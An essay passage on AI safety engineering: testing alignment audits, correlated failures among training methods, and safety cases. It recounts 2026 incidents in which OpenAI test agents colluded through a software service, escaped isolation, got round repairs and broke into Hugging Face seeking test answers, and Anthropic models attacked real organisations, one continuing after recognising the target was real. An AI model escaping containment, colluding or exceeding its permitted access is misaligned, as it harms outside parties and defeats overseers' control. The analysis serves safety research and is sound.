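Bowman suggests testing the checks by having researchers build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. If they succeed, the checks need work, but failure is weaker evidence that the checks are sound, because researchers can't try every kind of misaligned model. He expects the approach to become less dependable once AI is much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, since it might then get round the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. He hopes that earlier, well-aligned systems will have helped researchers find better methods by then.

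### Which methods fail together?

Bowman's plan needs checks that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked a similar question about the training methods themselves. They chose seven:

- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), another AI does the rating, using principles that people wrote.
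- In *weak-to-strong* training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In *representation engineering*, researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- In *iterated amplification*, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger one on the combined result.

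They then considered seven conditions that might defeat each method. The method might cost too much for companies to adopt. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps, learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or collude with other AIs. Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might cause bad behaviour in many others. Judging work might be no easier than doing it. Good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the method.

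| Method | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spread from a bad task | Hard to judge | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
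| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three methods are the cheapest ways to train a model on feedback, but five conditions could make all three fail. A company that combined them would have less defence in depth than it appeared to, because a single cause, such as a model learning early to feign good behaviour, could make them all fail at once. Duplicate computers running the same program are similarly vulnerable to a single bug.

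Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only the last condition clearly threatens both. But they know of no leading general-purpose system trained by debate, and the two methods might not work well together.

The table records judgements rather than measurements. It doesn't show how likely each condition is, and two methods with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. One row also conflicts with the accompanying text, which says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. If the text is right, four conditions threaten that method instead of two, and it looks much less attractive. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and outside controls, which may fail for different reasons and which companies depend on when training hasn't worked.

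### Choosing a less harmful failure

Most of these methods are meant to make a bad outcome less likely. Lukas Gloor, who studies how the future could contain great suffering, argued in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) that some researchers should instead try to make the outcome less bad if alignment fails. He called such measures "fail-safe", although they are closer to error-tolerant design because they are designed on the assumption that alignment may fail.

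Gloor's proposal is easiest to defend when two designs are equally likely to fail but one fails less harmfully. Developers should then choose the less harmful one. The choice is harder if that design fails more often, and some failures may be unacceptable in any form. The proposal also requires developers to predict something about how a system will behave after their plans for it have gone wrong.

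Limiting the failures of AI systems is already practical in a modest form. When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, finds that its task is impossible, it can stop and report this or keep looking for a way to succeed. Stopping is usually the less harmful failure, but in 2026 some agents kept looking.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several released and unreleased models could break into computer systems. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) initially described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct access to the internet, and most were not meant to communicate with one another, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

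OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both kinds of isolation failed. Agents in training began leaving one another messages in the software service on 12 May, and one used it to reach the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know how significant the activity was. On 4 July the agents' activity broke the service. Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

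Some agents then looked for the answers to their test on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained passwords and some private data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents taking part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

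OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had shut the attackers out, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so the staff used a freely available model on their own computers.

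The harm was also limited because the agents were trying to pass a test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents already had an answer they could submit, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join.

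OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It was already monitoring much of its training, but not these tests. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also stopped using the main model involved, isolated its tests more strongly and began training models to stop when a task is impossible.

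These changes required more computing and delayed training. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

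OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

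The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, so it had missed the first for about three months. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything either.

In the most serious case, a model extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after identifying the company as real. A second model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, before the hosting website automatically removed it. A third model broke into its target, then stopped by itself when it identified the target as real.

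Such break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. More than 99.99 per cent of runs had none, and 99.99 per cent is the figure that Byrnes's commenter had proposed for a narrower task. Even a success rate this high may be too low for a company that makes many thousands of attempts.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also blamed two faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now checks that tests are sealed, tells models which systems they may attack, and uses a program that can block escape attempts before they happen. It asks outside testers to take similar precautions and to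 confirm that every task has a solution.

Anthropic also examined a possible cause by training a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents in the spring and summer.

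### Were these bounded failures?

The incidents fit the definition in several ways. The known damage was limited and repairable. Investigators had detailed records of what the agents did and, in many cases, of their reasoning. One company's disclosure led another to find incidents it would otherwise have missed. Both companies then slowed profitable work to improve their safeguards. This resembles the A320 recall, when airlines corrected thousands of aircraft after an incident in which nobody died.

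But the companies had not designed most of what limited the harm. They had relied on isolation, which failed. Hugging Face's own staff and software stopped the largest attack, and the organisations affected in Anthropic's case were lucky that the models were only trying to finish an exercise. If a model with the same access had tried to destroy data or stay hidden, the damage could have been much worse. Because the harm was limited partly by luck, these incidents are weak evidence that the next failure will be limited too.

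The companies also had trouble learning from early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several. As with the MD-11's bearings, some people had seen part of the problem, but the right people hadn't recognised what it meant. Unlike aircraft parts, AI agents can also search for ways round a repair. The repair made in early July dealt with the faults that staff had found, and the agents got round it within days.

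OpenAI now expects to respond faster, which would help but may still leave agents time to act. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, or about 120 an hour if they were spread evenly over six days. Anthropic's program avoids this delay by blocking an action first, but only if it detects that the action is dangerous.

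New monitors also tend to look best when tested on past failures. In an earlier case, OpenAI replayed situations where a model had misbehaved and found that a new monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the actions the monitor missed to be minor. This is a sensible test, but it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

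Outsiders have had little time to check the companies' explanations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI by three investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out which training caused such behaviour and whether a company's remedies would remove the cause. The Decoder also reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning and might be the last. This is a personal judgement, but one reason to take it seriously is that the investigators could learn so much partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which a more capable system might not do.

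On balance, these failures were bounded, but they don't show that AI companies can reliably bound the next one. The best evidence for error tolerance came from Hugging Face, which could detect and repair an intrusion without knowing who or what was behind it.

### Safety cases for AI

A company might have found some of these weaknesses sooner by writing a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases. They start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

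For a test of an AI's hacking ability, the main claim might be that the test won't harm anyone outside it. The developers could support this with three smaller claims:

- The AI has no way to reach outside systems.
- If it finds a way, it will recognise the boundary and stop.
- If it doesn't stop, monitors will detect it and staff will halt the test in time.

Anthropic would have had to show that the connection was closed, and a simple check could have revealed that it was open. OpenAI would have had to explain how it would detect an escape, and might have noticed that its monitors weren't running on these tests. But OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the agents got out through faults that nobody knew about, so a reviewer could well have accepted the first claim, that the isolation would hold. The case would have been useful mainly because it also required the other two claims.

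Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists with long experience of assuring critical systems, examined AI companies' plans in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worried that the companies defined the system too narrowly. In the 2026 incidents, the relevant system included the model, the software service, the outside testing firm and the people who received the alerts.

Bloomfield and Rushby also thought the companies had said too little about which risks were tolerable, and that their methods lacked theories strong enough to give confidence in how an AI would behave. This is close to Byrnes's complaint. Feakins and colleagues likewise find serious limits in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed.

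These criticisms are a problem for the bumpers approach. Bowman accepts that it largely gives up on making principled, highly confident arguments for safety. Developers could still write a safety case for a model that had passed the audits, but it would depend on how many bad models the audits miss and whether different audits miss the same ones, and nobody has good figures for either. Developers who acknowledge this might be able to justify using the model for limited work under close monitoring, but not giving it wide access.

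In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs could continue. Much of the earlier discussion was about whether to release a model. But the agents that reached Hugging Face had begun evading their restrictions during training, and some of the models involved were never meant for release, so a review during training would have been better timed.

The rule would work somewhat like Westinghouse's automatic brake, because a run would stop unless somebody could justify continuing it. A company would still need reviewers willing to reject a case when a delay would be expensive. If it reviewed its own cases, it could make the kind of mistake Boeing made when it rated the failure of MCAS as less than catastrophic. Halting a run is also safe only while the AI remains inside the company's computers. During the July attack, agents had already gained control of part of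 another company's application and used it as a base, so stopping OpenAI's test could not by itself undo what they had left behind.
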